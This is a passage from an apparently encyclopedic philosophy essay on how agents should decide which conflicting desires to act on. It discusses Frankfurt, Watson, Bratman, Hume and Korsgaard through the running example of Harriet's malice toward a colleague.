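# Reflective endorsement and reflective stability: which desires to act on when motives conflict

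## Conflicting motives and the question of which to act on

People often want things they cannot have together, and they sometimes have desires they would rather not have. Philosophers of action and ethics ask how someone should decide which desires to act on when they conflict, and whether reflection can settle the matter. A person can also ask whether she should keep the values that her upbringing, her culture and human evolution happened to give her. An old answer is that reason should govern the passions, and much of the modern debate starts from doubts about that answer.

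In an example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and suffer, and wishes she did not. Suppose the colleague is about to present to a client, and Harriet has spotted a bad error in the slides. She can mention it or keep quiet.

In everyday talk of what somebody "really wants," people conflate three questions. In her case, which desire is stronger? Which is more fully her own, so that acting on it would be her own doing and not something that came over her? And which does she have most reason to act on? The answers can differ. Her malice may be stronger than her wish to be rid of it, and she may still not regard the malice as truly hers. Or she may embrace the rivalry wholeheartedly and yet have most reason to speak up, because her own job depends on keeping the client.

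### Desires, motives and values

A person who desires tea will typically make some, feel an urge for it if she can't, like the thought of it, and find her attention returning to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sorts theories of desire by which of these tendencies they treat as essential. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This section uses that as a working definition. A motive is a desire in its role of moving someone towards a particular act. A person can have a motive without acting on it, as Harriet has a motive to keep quiet even if she speaks.

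A value is something an agent judges worth wanting or pursuing, not just something she feels drawn to. Harriet is drawn to her colleague's misery but does not value it. In *Desires, Whims and Values* (2003), the philosopher Donald Hubin adds that a person's values can be roughly recognised because they last, tend to survive reflection, and explain many of her other desires. He is clear that this is not an analysis of what a value is.

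Harriet's desire that her colleague fail is a first-order desire, a desire about the world or one's own actions. Her wish to be without it is a desire about a desire. If she also wants her concern for fairness to be the motive that moves her to act, she has what Harry Frankfurt called a second-order volition. Frankfurt used such volitions to explain identification, the relation that makes a desire the agent's own rather than a force acting on her.

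### Why strength is hard to measure

On the usual definition, one desire is stronger than another if the agent would act on it when all else is equal and she believes she can satisfy either desire but not both. This makes strength a matter of what a person is disposed to do. But when Harriet asks herself what to do about the slides, she is trying to decide what to do, not predict what she will do. If she learned that she would probably act on her malice, she might sensibly respond by emailing the correction at once to prevent that.

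The strength of a desire is also less definite than the definition suggests. In *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, Derek Baker shows that how intense a desire feels and how much it moves us can differ, though we naturally associate both with strength. Someone might be delighted to find her office clean but never clean it, yet go out in the rain for another coffee that will give her hardly any satisfaction. Baker has no clear intuition about which she wants more, and he suspects that there is no common scale for adding felt intensity and effect on choice. Even feelings are hard to compare with one another. The pride of finishing a first marathon clearly exceeds the pleasure of a mediocre sitcom, but when two such feelings are close in intensity, there is often no fact about which is greater. Motivation also shifts with the surroundings, which is why advertisements work.

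Baker's own solution is that an agent's judgement about what she wants most can help make itself true. He compares her to a judge whose ruling on an unclear statute partly fixes what the law is, because officials and lawyers then act on it. Someone who concludes that she wants a career in music more than one in law will plan and direct her willpower accordingly, and a strong desire consists partly in those dispositions. If Baker is right, an agent sometimes cannot consult the strength of her desires as an independent fact, because her judgement partly determines that strength.

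Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, counts two dimensions that concern desires over time, persistence (how long a desire lasts and how well it resists being undermined) and recurrence (how often it comes back), alongside feeling, motivation and a kind of valuation. He treats none of them as the essence of strength. In a case he adapts from Alfred Mele, a psychiatrist attracted to a patient may feel the attraction more intensely even though her desires to do right and to keep her career are stronger. Burdman also cites an experiment by Juliano and Brandon (1998), in which smokers reported more craving when they were led to expect a chance to smoke soon. He thinks the desire felt more pressing but was no stronger. The experiment shows that reports of craving depend on when people are asked, but it doesn't establish his reading, since someone who equates strength with felt intensity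 would say that the desire got stronger.

David Hume had already distinguished calm passions from weak ones and violent passions from strong ones in *Of the causes of the violent passions*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature*. He observed that a passion usually stops causing agitation once it has become a settled principle of action. So Harriet might feel malice at every meeting without it ever changing what she does, while her decency, which she hardly ever feels, governs nearly all her conduct.

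### What strength leaves open

Even a perfect measure of a desire's strength would not settle whether the desire is the person's own or gives them a reason to act. Hubin points to a difference in how people talk. A patient tells her psychiatrist "I have a desire for x" when she would like to be rid of the desire, but "I want x" when she would like advice on how to get x. Hubin uses the term "alien" for desires that a person feels but does not identify with, such as an unwilling addict's craving.

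Alien desires are a problem for the popular view that a person's reasons for acting are grounded in her own desires or similar states. Hubin calls those who hold this view neo-Humeans. On the standard version, every intrinsic desire supplies some reason, so a loving mother with a sudden urge to kill her baby has a reason to do it, though one that is far outweighed. Neo-Humeans can reply that we would not notice such a reason, just as passengers in a speeding boat cannot tell whether a feeble propeller is pushing against the powerful one driving them forward. Hubin thinks this defence works for passing whims but finds it much less plausible for alien desires. These can be persistent and very strong, so neo-Humeans would need some way to cap the weight of the reasons they supply.

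He proposes instead that a desire supplies a reason only if it does not conflict with the agent's values. A man walking home in a suit has a reason to splash through puddles if he feels like it, because doing so conflicts with none of his values. Harriet has no reason at all to let her colleague walk into disaster.

Whether Harriet's malice gives her an outweighed reason or no reason at all matters if the malice grows. If every desire gives a reason in proportion to its strength, strong enough malice would make keeping quiet the thing she had most reason to do. On Hubin's proposal it never would, as long as her values stayed the same. But he leaves open what makes something a value and what to say when one value favours a desire that another rules out, and the worth of his proposal would depend on the answers.

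### Conflicts that facts can settle

Some conflicts go away when a person learns something. Identifying them requires distinguishing instrumental from intrinsic desires. An instrumental desire is for something as a means, as in Hubin's example of wanting to put money in a vending machine because one wants a candy bar. An intrinsic desire is for something at least partly for its own sake. A single desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep.

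Instrumental desires depend on beliefs, which can be false. Hubin's gullible Gil wants to buy a body-building course advertised in a comic book because he thinks it will give him muscles that will win Gwendolyn's attention. The course doesn't work, and once he knows this, his desire for her attention gives him no reason to buy it. Similarly, Harriet may want her colleague to fail only because she thinks they are competing for one promotion, when there are in fact two posts.

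Harriet's wish to be rid of the malice could be instrumental as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many desires about desires are. For example, someone may want not to act on his urge to shout at a drunk under his window only because he doesn't want rocks thrown at it. If Harriet objected to her malice only because she feared being found out, then proof that nobody would ever know would end the conflict by removing her objection and leaving the malice in place.

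In the hard version, Harriet wants her colleague to suffer for its own sake, and she also wants, for its own sake, not to be someone who wants that. Neither desire now rests on a mistaken belief about how to get something else she wants. The first desire is plausible. Hume writes in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that when someone injures him, he often desires the offender's "evil and punishment" apart from any advantage to himself.

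More information might still change what Harriet wants, but a change of desire after learning a fact doesn't show that the old desire was in error. Hubin imagines a woman who loves the taste of tripe but would lose all appetite for it, purely out of squeamishness, if she were vividly aware of where it comes from. It seems odd to conclude that she has no reason to eat it now. Likewise, if Harriet pictured the failed presentation in detail, she might be sickened or she might enjoy it, but neither reaction would correct a false belief.

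### Hume on ends, and the difficulty he leaves

Hume thought that reason goes no further than this. Roughly, he argued that reasoning discovers either abstract relations between ideas or relations of cause and effect, and that neither discovery moves anyone who is indifferent to the things related. Learning that exercise causes health, for example, won't move me if I care about neither. So reason alone never produces an action. And since only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, reason alone never opposes a passion either, which is why Hume called it "the slave of the passions".

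Hume also argues that a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be false. We can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when we choose means that won't achieve its end, and in both cases the mistake is in the accompanying judgement. He accepts that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

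Hume thought that when people feel reason restraining passion, usually a calm passion is restraining a violent one. On this account, Harriet's cool disapproval of her malice is also a passion, which she may mistake for reason because it causes so little disturbance.

She also cannot avoid this problem by giving a reason for each thing she wants. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. The chain of reasons cannot go back forever, so it has to end in something desirable for its own sake.

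In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume gives reason a considerable share in moral decisions, because only reason can tell us what our actions and qualities lead to. The essay *Hume's Ethics* (2023) rejects the common reading of him as a moral sceptic or irrationalist. Hubin notes that scholars even dispute whether Hume had a theory of reasons for acting, which is why Hubin speaks of "neo-Humeans".

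The premise most open to objection is that passions represent nothing. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie have each defended the view that to desire something is for it to seem good to you. If they are right, Harriet's malice makes her colleague's suffering seem good to her, and that appearance could be false. But this helps her only if there is some fact about what is good, and anyone who claims there is must explain what that fact is and how she could discover it.

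If there is no such fact, or none Harriet can consult, then any standard she uses to judge her malice is another of her own attitudes. She needs a reason to judge the malice by her wish to be rid of it, rather than the other way round. If she started from the malice, she could call the wish squeamish and want to be rid of that instead. The wish is a desire about a desire, but that doesn't explain why it should take priority. Its calmness doesn't explain this either, since people can be calmly cruel. If she uses some further attitude to decide between the two, she can ask why that attitude should take priority. She could instead consider what an improved version of herself would want, but Carlsmith argues that she would still have to choose which improved version to defer to.

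If every standard for judging a desire is another attitude of the same agent, the central difficulty is to explain what gives that attitude its authority. Many proposed answers appeal to reflection, and they use several terms that are easy to confuse.

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of a motive after she has considered what it is, where it came from and what it leads to. Harriet may endorse her concern for fairness but not her malice.

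Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's judgements and principles agree after she has adjusted each in light of the other. Harriet would be closer to it if she had believed both that nobody deserves to suffer and that a colleague who cheats deserves to, and had then revised one belief to fit the other.

A set of values is reflectively stable if someone who holds it would keep it on reflection, judging by those same values. Harriet's present values are not stable if she would revise them on reflection, while those of a woman who felt the same malice and admired cruelty might be.

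## Higher-order desires and identifying with a motive

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) began the best-known attempt to explain why Harriet's wish to be rid of her malice should have authority over that malice. Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in caring which of their desires move them to act. He thought this also explained how one of a person's desires can be more truly her own than another, even though she has both.

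### Frankfurt's theory of 1971

The theory starts from first-order desires, which Frankfurt understood very broadly. Someone can want to do something without feeling anything about it, without knowing she wants it, and while wanting something else much more. So Harriet may want her colleague to fail even if she sincerely denies it.

Frankfurt reserved the word "will" for a desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. This is different from an intention. If Harriet had firmly decided to mention the error, but malice kept her silent in the meeting, she intended to speak but malice was her will.

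Frankfurt called desires about desires second-order desires, and some of them have no bearing on the will. He imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better. The physician doesn't want to take the drug, and before the craving starts he might sensibly make sure he can't get any.

Someone with a second-order volition wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, and Frankfurt argued that she must already have that desire. The physician can want to have a craving he lacks, but Harriet can't coherently want her concern for fairness to make her speak unless she has some such concern.

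Frankfurt thought that second-order volitions, and not second-order desires in general, were essential to being a person. He used the word "wanton" for a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. Animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton can be clever and deliberate at length about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

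### The three addicts

Lecture notes from Pomona College compare Frankfurt's main examples, which are three drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be his will, but he acts on the craving. Frankfurt held that this man can truly say that the force moving him is not his own and that he takes the drug against his will. Frankfurt uses the case to show that someone can do what he wants, in the ordinary sense, and still suffer a defeat.

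The wanton addict may have the same craving and the same desire to refrain as the unwilling addict, but he has no preference about which prevails. If their conflicts have the same outcome and only the unwilling addict has lost anything, this suggests but does not establish that his volition makes the difference. He presumably also thinks that the drug is ruining his life, and that judgement might explain the difference instead.

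The willing addict is delighted with his craving and wants it to move him. He would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be, so Frankfurt says he lacks freedom of the will. But he still takes the drug freely and is morally responsible for taking it. Frankfurt concludes that a desire can be someone's own even if he could not have got rid of it. So whether Harriet's malice is her own does not depend on whether she could stop feeling it.

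The example of the willing addict also illustrates the difference between two questions that are easy to confuse. In *Reasons and Passions* (2002), T. M. Scanlon distinguishes the question of when we can fairly praise or criticise someone for an attitude from the question of what makes that attitude part of who she is. He thinks that over twenty-five years Frankfurt moved from the question about moral appraisal towards an ideal of psychic health. Harriet can ask both questions about her malice, and the answers may differ.

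### Watson's objection and the regress

Four years after Frankfurt's essay, Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argued that second-order volitions could not do what Frankfurt wanted them to do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On Frankfurt's account, an agent identifies with one of two conflicting desires by having a volition in its favour, of a higher order than any volition she has about its rival.
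2. That volition is itself only another desire of hers.
3. Having a desire is not enough to make it her own in the relevant sense. If it were, the unwilling addict's craving would be his own.
4. Being about another desire is not enough either, since she might not care which of her second-order desires prevails.
5. So a volition's being of a higher order does not explain how it could make a first-order desire her own.

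Watson says that adding second-order volitions to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". Frankfurt might deny the fourth premise by saying that to have a volition is to care which desire wins. But Harriet could want fairness to win and also regard that want as an intrusion, her mother's voice telling her to be nice. She would then care which desire wins without endorsing that concern.

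The obvious repair, requiring that the volition also be her own, leads to a regress. Suppose a desire is an agent's own only if she has a volition in its favour, and a volition can make a desire her own only if the volition is itself her own. Then Harriet's concern for fairness is hers only if she has a second-order volition in its favour. That volition is hers only if she has a third-order volition in its favour, and so on without end.

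She could avoid the regress by stopping at a volition that is not her own. But then a desire that is not hers can make another desire hers, and Frankfurt would have to explain why her malice could not do the same. Or she could stop at a volition that is her own for some other reason. But that reason might also have made her concern for fairness her own, without any higher-order desire.

Even if she could have infinitely many volitions, that would not help either. She might have one endless series favouring fairness and another favouring malice, and she could not choose between them by counting orders. Frankfurt knew that second-order desires could conflict. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will*, gives the example of someone who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. Frankfurt thought that a conflict of this kind severe enough to stop a man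 from siding with any of his first-order desires "destroys him as a person".

### Watson's alternative

Watson thinks that people deciding what to do usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not by inspecting their desires. Harriet asks whether to mention the error. If she concludes that she should, her reasons for mentioning it are also reasons to want her desire to do so to prevail. She may well then form a second-order volition, but on Watson's view both the volition and any special status it has come from her judgement about what to do.

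He therefore distinguishes two systems in an agent. Her valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, produce her judgements about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that actually move her. The two must overlap a good deal, because we would doubt that someone held a value if it never inclined her to act. A person acts freely to the extent that what determines her judgements also determines her actions. The unwilling addict is unfree because his craving moves him independently of what he judges worth doing.

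Knowing what someone wants is not enough to tell which system the want belongs to. Watson notes that a person may want to eat because she is hungry, because she wants to be well nourished, or because eating is pleasant. He also contrasts two men who abstain from sex, both of whom feel sexual desire but only one of whom places any value on satisfying it. The first decides that celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life, but counts what he gives up as a loss. The second thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no reason to act on them.

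Feelings of conscience don't automatically count as values either. Someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may still feel averse to it and guilty about it, though she no longer sees any justification for staying married. Watson puts this aversion in the same class as appetites, because it persists independently of her judgement. Harriet's wish to be rid of her malice could be like this. If she sees nothing wrong with malice when she thinks about it, and wants to be rid of it only out of habit, then on Watson's account her wish has no more authority than the malice.

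Disowned beliefs also suggest that judgement matters more than higher-order desire. In *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and Michael Smith point out that beliefs too can be more or less someone's own, and that it is not very plausible that a belief is one's own just when one desires to have it. Frankfurt himself used the example of an obsessional thought that the sun is about to explode. A man troubled by that thought might also wish to be without it, but his judging it false better explains why it isn't what he really thinks.

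Watson's objection to Frankfurt may also apply to Watson's own appeal to the valuational system. He argues that nobody can coherently dissociate herself from her whole valuational system, because she can reject some of her values only from the standpoint of others. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that any particular value is her own. Similarly, someone who acts intentionally must act on some desire, but it doesn't follow that each of her desires is her own.

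Watson has a better reply, which is that a value stops being Harriet's if she sincerely repudiates it, whereas an addict can repudiate a craving for years and still have it. So a value can't be alien to her in quite the way a craving can. This is an advantage over Frankfurt's volitions, but only if we can tell what she values. Watson admits that a desire can influence a person's evaluations for as long as it lasts. Harriet may think during the meeting that her colleague deserves to be humiliated, but not think so before or afterwards. He suggests identifying her values by what she would say in a cool moment when she wasn't deceiving herself.

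But people also wholeheartedly do things they do not judge best. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II*, Watson later conceded that someone may do such a thing freely because "one loves doing it". Suppose Harriet thinks she ought to speak up but keeps quiet, enjoys every minute, and has no wish to be different. On Watson's 1975 account, her own will obstructs her, as the unwilling addict's does, which is hard to believe. Watson could reply that if she fully embraces her silence, she must value it. But then "valuing" would no longer mean judging something worth doing, and he would need another explanation of what it is to embrace a motive.

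### Commitment, wholeheartedness and satisfaction

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He wrote that when a person identifies decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so that no further question remains. Watson thought this arbitrary if it just meant refusing to go any higher. He added that if commitment is enough to settle the question, Harriet could commit herself directly to speaking up, without the hierarchy. Adrian Piper objects that a person cannot simply decide whether a question remains. If Harriet's motives are still suspect, questions about them remain however firmly she has stopped asking, and lacking the stamina to continue does not give authority to the desire at which she stops.

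Frankfurt tried again in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), comparing reflection on one's desires to checking arithmetic. Bas Peeters (2016) discusses the comparison in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Someone who has added up a column of figures can check the answer, then check the check, and so on. She can stop without being arbitrary once her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. Similarly, a person can stop reflecting on her desires when she finds no conflict and expects none. Frankfurt says that deciding at that point makes the desire fully her own.

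The comparison with arithmetic shows that stopping need not be arbitrary, which answers part of Watson's complaint. It explains less about why the decision has authority. In arithmetic, it matters that checks agree because there is a correct sum, and the decision to stop checking doesn't make it correct. If Harriet's decision makes fairness her own, she can't have been checking earlier whether it was already her own. Perhaps she was checking whether she was in conflict, which she could get wrong. But then the absence of conflict seems to matter more than the decision, which is close to the view Frankfurt adopted next.

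A decision may also leave the conflict unresolved. Frankfurt describes a man who wants to compliment an acquaintance on an achievement but also notices a jealous desire to injure him. Frankfurt says that by identifying with the wish to compliment him, the man makes the jealous desire external, so that the conflict is now between that desire and the man himself. Peeters retells the story with a student whose rival has received a higher grade. The student might side with the wish to compliment his rival only because he wants others, and himself, to see him as a good person. Harriet might disown her malice for the same reason.

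David Velleman had made a more general version of this criticism, using Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. On Velleman's reading, the man became ill because he tried to dissociate himself from his hatred, which is what Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt replied that repression pushes a desire out of consciousness, which identification doesn't require. The reply fits Harriet's case, since she knows that she is malicious, but it doesn't address Velleman's further charge that people who identify with some of their motives are imagining that they consist only of those.

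By *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt had concluded that a decision could not end the regress, because a person can be divided about her decisions too. He now said that she identifies with a desire when she endorses it through a higher-order desire and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Being satisfied means only that she has no tendency or inclination to change her condition. She need not approve of it or believe anything about it. Frankfurt argued that this stops the regress because satisfaction is not a further attitude that would itself need endorsement.

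This solves the regress as stated above, because the higher-order desire is her own for a reason that isn't another desire. But people can lack any inclination to change because they are depressed, bored or exhausted. Velleman notes that in depression, this lack of inclination may come from a psychic force that we would normally regard as alien.

Frankfurt anticipated part of this worry. He said that the lack of any inclination to change must not be "wantonly unselfconscious", so someone who has never considered her condition doesn't count as satisfied. But a person can understand her condition and be too tired to want a different one. Suppose an unwilling addict stops struggling against his craving after twenty years. He still thinks the drug has ruined his life, but he no longer wants to resist it, or even wishes he wanted to. If his low opinion of the drug is enough to make him dissatisfied,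 then satisfaction depends on his judgments, and Frankfurt's view becomes closer to Watson's. If it isn't enough, then on Frankfurt's account the craving has become his own because he was too tired to keep resisting it.

Frankfurt (2005) comes close to accepting the second result in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*. He says that people take responsibility for their attitudes by consenting to them, whether with approval or "in weary resignation". This is a somewhat plausible account of when people stop being bystanders to their motives. The worn-out addict can no longer say that he is fighting a force that overpowers him. But he has not endorsed the craving, so identifying with a motive in Frankfurt's later sense doesn't show that a person approves of it.

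Frankfurt also treated wholeheartedness as an ideal. Simon Feldman and Allan Hazlett dispute this in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, using cases in which ambivalence contributes to a person's wellbeing. If they are right, Harriet need not aim to be of one mind about everything. Their cases wouldn't refute an account of ownership, though, since it may sometimes be good for a person that neither of two desires is fully hers.

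### Bratman's self-governing policies

Michael Bratman agrees with Watson that a hierarchy made only of desires cannot show which level represents the agent's own standpoint, so he looks for a different kind of attitude. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he starts from the facts that adults reflect on their motives, make plans and policies, and see themselves as agents who persist over time.

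Plans allow people to coordinate what they do at different times. If Harriet decides on Monday to email the correction on Tuesday, her intention refers to something that she herself will do the next day. A policy is a more general plan for a kind of situation. Bratman is most interested in what he calls self-governing policies, which settle how much weight to give various considerations in deliberation. Harriet might have a policy of giving no weight to the prospect of her colleague's embarrassment.

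The argument that such policies speak for her draws on John Locke's idea that psychological links make someone the same person over time. *Structures of Agency*, a review of Bratman's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains the reasoning. Memories and intentions by their nature refer to the same person at other times, whereas desires and beliefs do not, even if they last for years. Policies are a kind of intention, so they help make Harriet one continuing agent. When a policy governs which desires she acts on, Harriet herself therefore governs them. This would answer Watson, because a policy's authority comes from its role in her life, not its place in a hierarchy.

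Bratman's account also works when a person's judgements about value don't determine what to do. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's young Frenchman, who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The young man may have no view about which is better. If he settles on a policy of giving his mother's needs more weight, that policy can still establish where he stands.

It's less clear that organizing a life gives a policy authority over it. Suppose a woman decided as a child never to count her own tiredness as a reason to stop. The policy has shaped her career and her friendships, and at forty she feels as if somebody else had imposed it on her. Bratman's requirement that the agent be satisfied with the policy may help. He means roughly that no other self-governing policy of hers challenges it. If she has adopted a policy of looking after herself, the old one no longer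 clearly has authority over her life. If she only feels estranged and has settled on nothing else, Bratman's account implies that the old policy still has that authority. He could reply that she has no other standpoint yet. But she is complaining that the standpoint she has isn't hers, and part of her complaint is that it has organized her life so thoroughly.

Edward Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, raises a similar problem with an "unwilling but planning addict". We can imagine him saving money, learning his dealer's hours and preparing excuses for work. His intentions are stable, yet he hates what he does. Bratman can reply that these are plans for getting the drug, not policies about what to treat as a reason. But this reply no longer works if the addict gets tired of arguing with himself and adopts a general policy of giving in to the craving. He might be as estranged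 from that policy as he was from the craving.

Bratman says that a self-governing policy of not treating a desire for revenge as a reason excludes both reasoning that begins "I desire revenge" and reasoning that begins "revenge is a justifying consideration". The reviewer doubts that one policy could exclude both, because the thought that revenge is justified isn't about what the agent desires. Harriet could keep strictly to her policy of ignoring her malice and still stay silent because it seems to her that her colleague deserves it.

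Elijah Millgram regards Bratman's account as the best statement of the central ideas in this debate, and he uses it to argue that those ideas don't work. He rejects the search for a psychological state that the agent doesn't disavow, and he doubts that agency has to be unified. He thinks people assume it must be because the only alternative they consider is an agent who has disintegrated. If he is right, there may be no single part of Harriet that speaks for her.

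### Whether Harriet's own motives give her reasons

Suppose Harriet keeps quiet out of malice, although she wants to be moved by fairness, judges that she should speak, and has a policy of ignoring the rivalry. Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman can all say that the malice is not her own. They disagree when her volitions, judgements and policies conflict.

If Harriet still thinks her malice is bad but has wearily accepted it, the malice is her own on Frankfurt's later view and alien on Watson's. On Bratman's view, whether it is hers depends on whether she still has a policy against it. If she thinks she should speak but relishes her silence without reservation, Frankfurt would count the malice as hers, while Watson's original account would not. Bratman would ask whether she has a policy of giving weight to the rivalry, and enjoying her silence for one afternoon isn't enough to show that she does.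 If ownership is supposed to tell us what Harriet stands for, Frankfurt's verdict seems right when she relishes her silence, and Watson's seems better when she is resigned to her malice.

Even where these philosophers agree, Scanlon would say that disowning the malice doesn't clear her of it. He imagines being annoyed with a colleague and therefore thinking it worth mentioning, in a department meeting, an incident that makes the colleague look bad. He may decide on reflection that making the colleague look bad is no reason to mention it. Scanlon thinks that such reactions, if they recur, still belong to a person and matter to a moral assessment of him, even if he rejects and controls them. These attitudes ought to respond to his judgement, and other people have reason to care about them. Similarly, a wife may appreciate that her husband always reminds himself to consider her feelings, and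 still regret that he needs reminding.

Frankfurt holds that someone who renounces an inclination and struggles conscientiously against it is no longer responsible for still having it. This is convincing for an impulse that has no apparent source, but less so for Harriet's malice, which returns at every meeting and affects how she sees her colleague's mistakes.

Frankfurt writes that a desire by itself gives a person not a reason but "a problem": whether to identify with it. He imagines having a sudden desire to kill his beloved son. Because he doesn't identify with the desire, he says, he has no reason to act on it, not even a weak one. Hubin reaches the same verdict on alien desires, but he appeals to the agent's values. If a person does identify with a desire, Frankfurt says, she gives its satisfaction some place among her priorities, however low.

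So if Harriet wholeheartedly embraced her malice, she would have some reason to let her colleague fail. Frankfurt cannot avoid this conclusion within his theory, because he says that the unity of a free will is "purely structural" and implies nothing about what the person desires, and he holds that things are important to a person only because of what she cares about. Anyone who thinks that another person's suffering is never a reason to stay silent will conclude that a motive can be fully someone's own and still give her no reason to act on it.

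Neither Watson's nor Bratman's account ensures that the motives Harriet identifies with are worth acting on. Watson says that values provide reasons, but he identifies Harriet's values with what she would calmly defend, and she could calmly defend something that isn't worth pursuing. On Bratman's account, a self-governing policy determines what she will treat as a reason, but she might treat the wrong things as reasons. The reviewer of Bratman's essays imagines a parent who believes that the welfare of two other children matters more than her own child's, but whose policy is to give her own child's welfare more weight. He doubts that Bratman has shown this policy to be rational.

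A disowned desire can still affect what a person has reason to do. Watson accepts that an unsatisfied desire can cause suffering, and that this is a reason to get rid of it, whether by satisfying it or by taking a cold shower. If Harriet's malice makes every meeting miserable, she may have a good reason to ask for a transfer. A person can also disown a motive that she ought to act on, as Huckleberry Finn does when he condemns himself for helping a runaway slave. To conclude that she has reason to act on a motive because it is her own, Harriet would need a further premise, such as Christine Korsgaard's view that reflective endorsement is what makes a motive a reason.

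## Reflective endorsement as the test of a reason

On Korsgaard's view, a motive gives someone a reason to act if she would endorse it on reflection, and no reason otherwise, however strong it is. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), Korsgaard finds earlier versions of this test in Hume, who applied it to our moral feelings, and in the twentieth-century philosopher Bernard Williams, who applied it to the values of whole societies. She thinks agents have to apply it to each of their own motives.

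The test is whether a value is justified, and a good explanation of a value can fail to justify it. Readers of Bernard Mandeville, an early eighteenth-century satirist, thought he was claiming that politicians invented virtue to control people. That might explain why people make sacrifices for virtue, but as Korsgaard points out, someone who came to believe it would have little motive to keep making them.

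### Hume's self-approval test

Hume thought that our disapproval makes an act vicious, so Harriet can't check her disapproval of malice against an independent fact about malice. She can still ask whether she has reason to be glad that she feels it and to let it guide her.

Hume traced moral feelings to sympathy, by which he meant our tendency to catch other people's feelings. When we judge someone's character, we set our own interests aside and sympathise with the people around her. We also judge her traits by the effects such traits usually have, even if they have different effects in her case.

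Korsgaard finds in Hume's *Treatise* a general test for any faculty that produces judgements, which is whether the faculty judges itself favourably. Hume never states the test, and she infers it from the contrast between his conclusions about reasoning and the moral sense. Reasoning fails because a belief, for Hume, is a lively idea, and the more we reason about whether our reasoning is reliable, the less lively the idea becomes, until we have no conviction left. The moral sense passes because, when we learn that our moral feelings come from sympathy, we approve of sympathy too, and so find "nothing but what is great and good" in their origin.

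Harriet's disapproval of malice does well on this test, because it comes from concern for other people, which she also approves of. Her malice might not do well, because she would probably think less of it if she traced it to envy of her colleague's talent.

But a cruel moral sense might approve of itself too. Korsgaard thinks Hume got the idea from Francis Hutcheson, who considered a similar objection. We would condemn a moral sense that approved of malice, but the objector says this judgement would be trivial if it only reflected the moral sense we happen to have. Hutcheson replied that we can judge a moral sense only from the point of view of the moral sense itself, benevolence or self-interest. We can't step outside all three and still ask whether something is good.

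If Hutcheson is right, the only serious challenge to morality comes from self-interest. Hume took up that challenge in his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, where he argued that virtue makes people happier. Benevolent feelings are pleasant in themselves, they make others like us, and satisfying them is as rewarding as satisfying any other desire. People get these benefits only if they care about others for their own sake, so Hume is saying that it's good for us to be kind people, not recommending kindness as a means to pleasure.

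This is a reasonable answer to someone with ordinary human feelings. It wouldn't persuade a creature that enjoyed malice and whose moral sense approved of it, because that creature's morality and self-interest would agree as well as ours do. Hume could say that we aren't such creatures and need not care what they would approve of. But then passing the test shows only that we have no reason to get rid of our moral sense, not that it is better than theirs.

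### The lawyer and the second will

Korsgaard's main objection is that a person can approve of a disposition in general and still have to decide whether to act on it now. She imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died, apparently leaving his money to medical research. Going through his papers, the lawyer finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. Nobody else knows about the later will, and the lawyer is tempted to suppress it.

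The lawyer knows that she would hate herself for suppressing the will, and because she has read Hume, she also knows why. People disapprove of injustice because unjust acts generally tend to bring down the system of justice. Suppressing this will would not have that effect and would only pay for medical research. Her disapproval therefore depends on a feature that most unjust acts have and this one lacks, and she may well conclude that her disapproval gives her no reason to produce the will.

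Hume could reply that the lawyer will suffer for it anyway, because sympathy makes her see herself as others would see her if they knew. Korsgaard accepts that this might even stop her. But the lawyer would then regard her guilt as an obstacle and cure herself of it if she could, so it would have power over her but no authority.

A Humean might answer that lawyers should be disposed not to reconsider the law whenever an heir seems undeserving, since lawyers who do will often judge badly. That is a good reason to train lawyers to be scrupulous, but it doesn't give this lawyer, who by hypothesis has judged the consequences correctly, a reason to produce the will now. Korsgaard adds that if arguments about the usefulness of general rules persuade the lawyer, she has become a kind of utilitarian and no longer holds Hume's view in the *Treatise*.

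The lawyer can't stop at usefulness either. She has found that she is inclined to do what is useful, just as she was inclined to avoid injustice, and she can ask whether this inclination gives her a reason. Korsgaard concludes that if our dispositions get their authority from reflective endorsement, then particular motives need endorsement too.

### Williams on reflection and ethical knowledge

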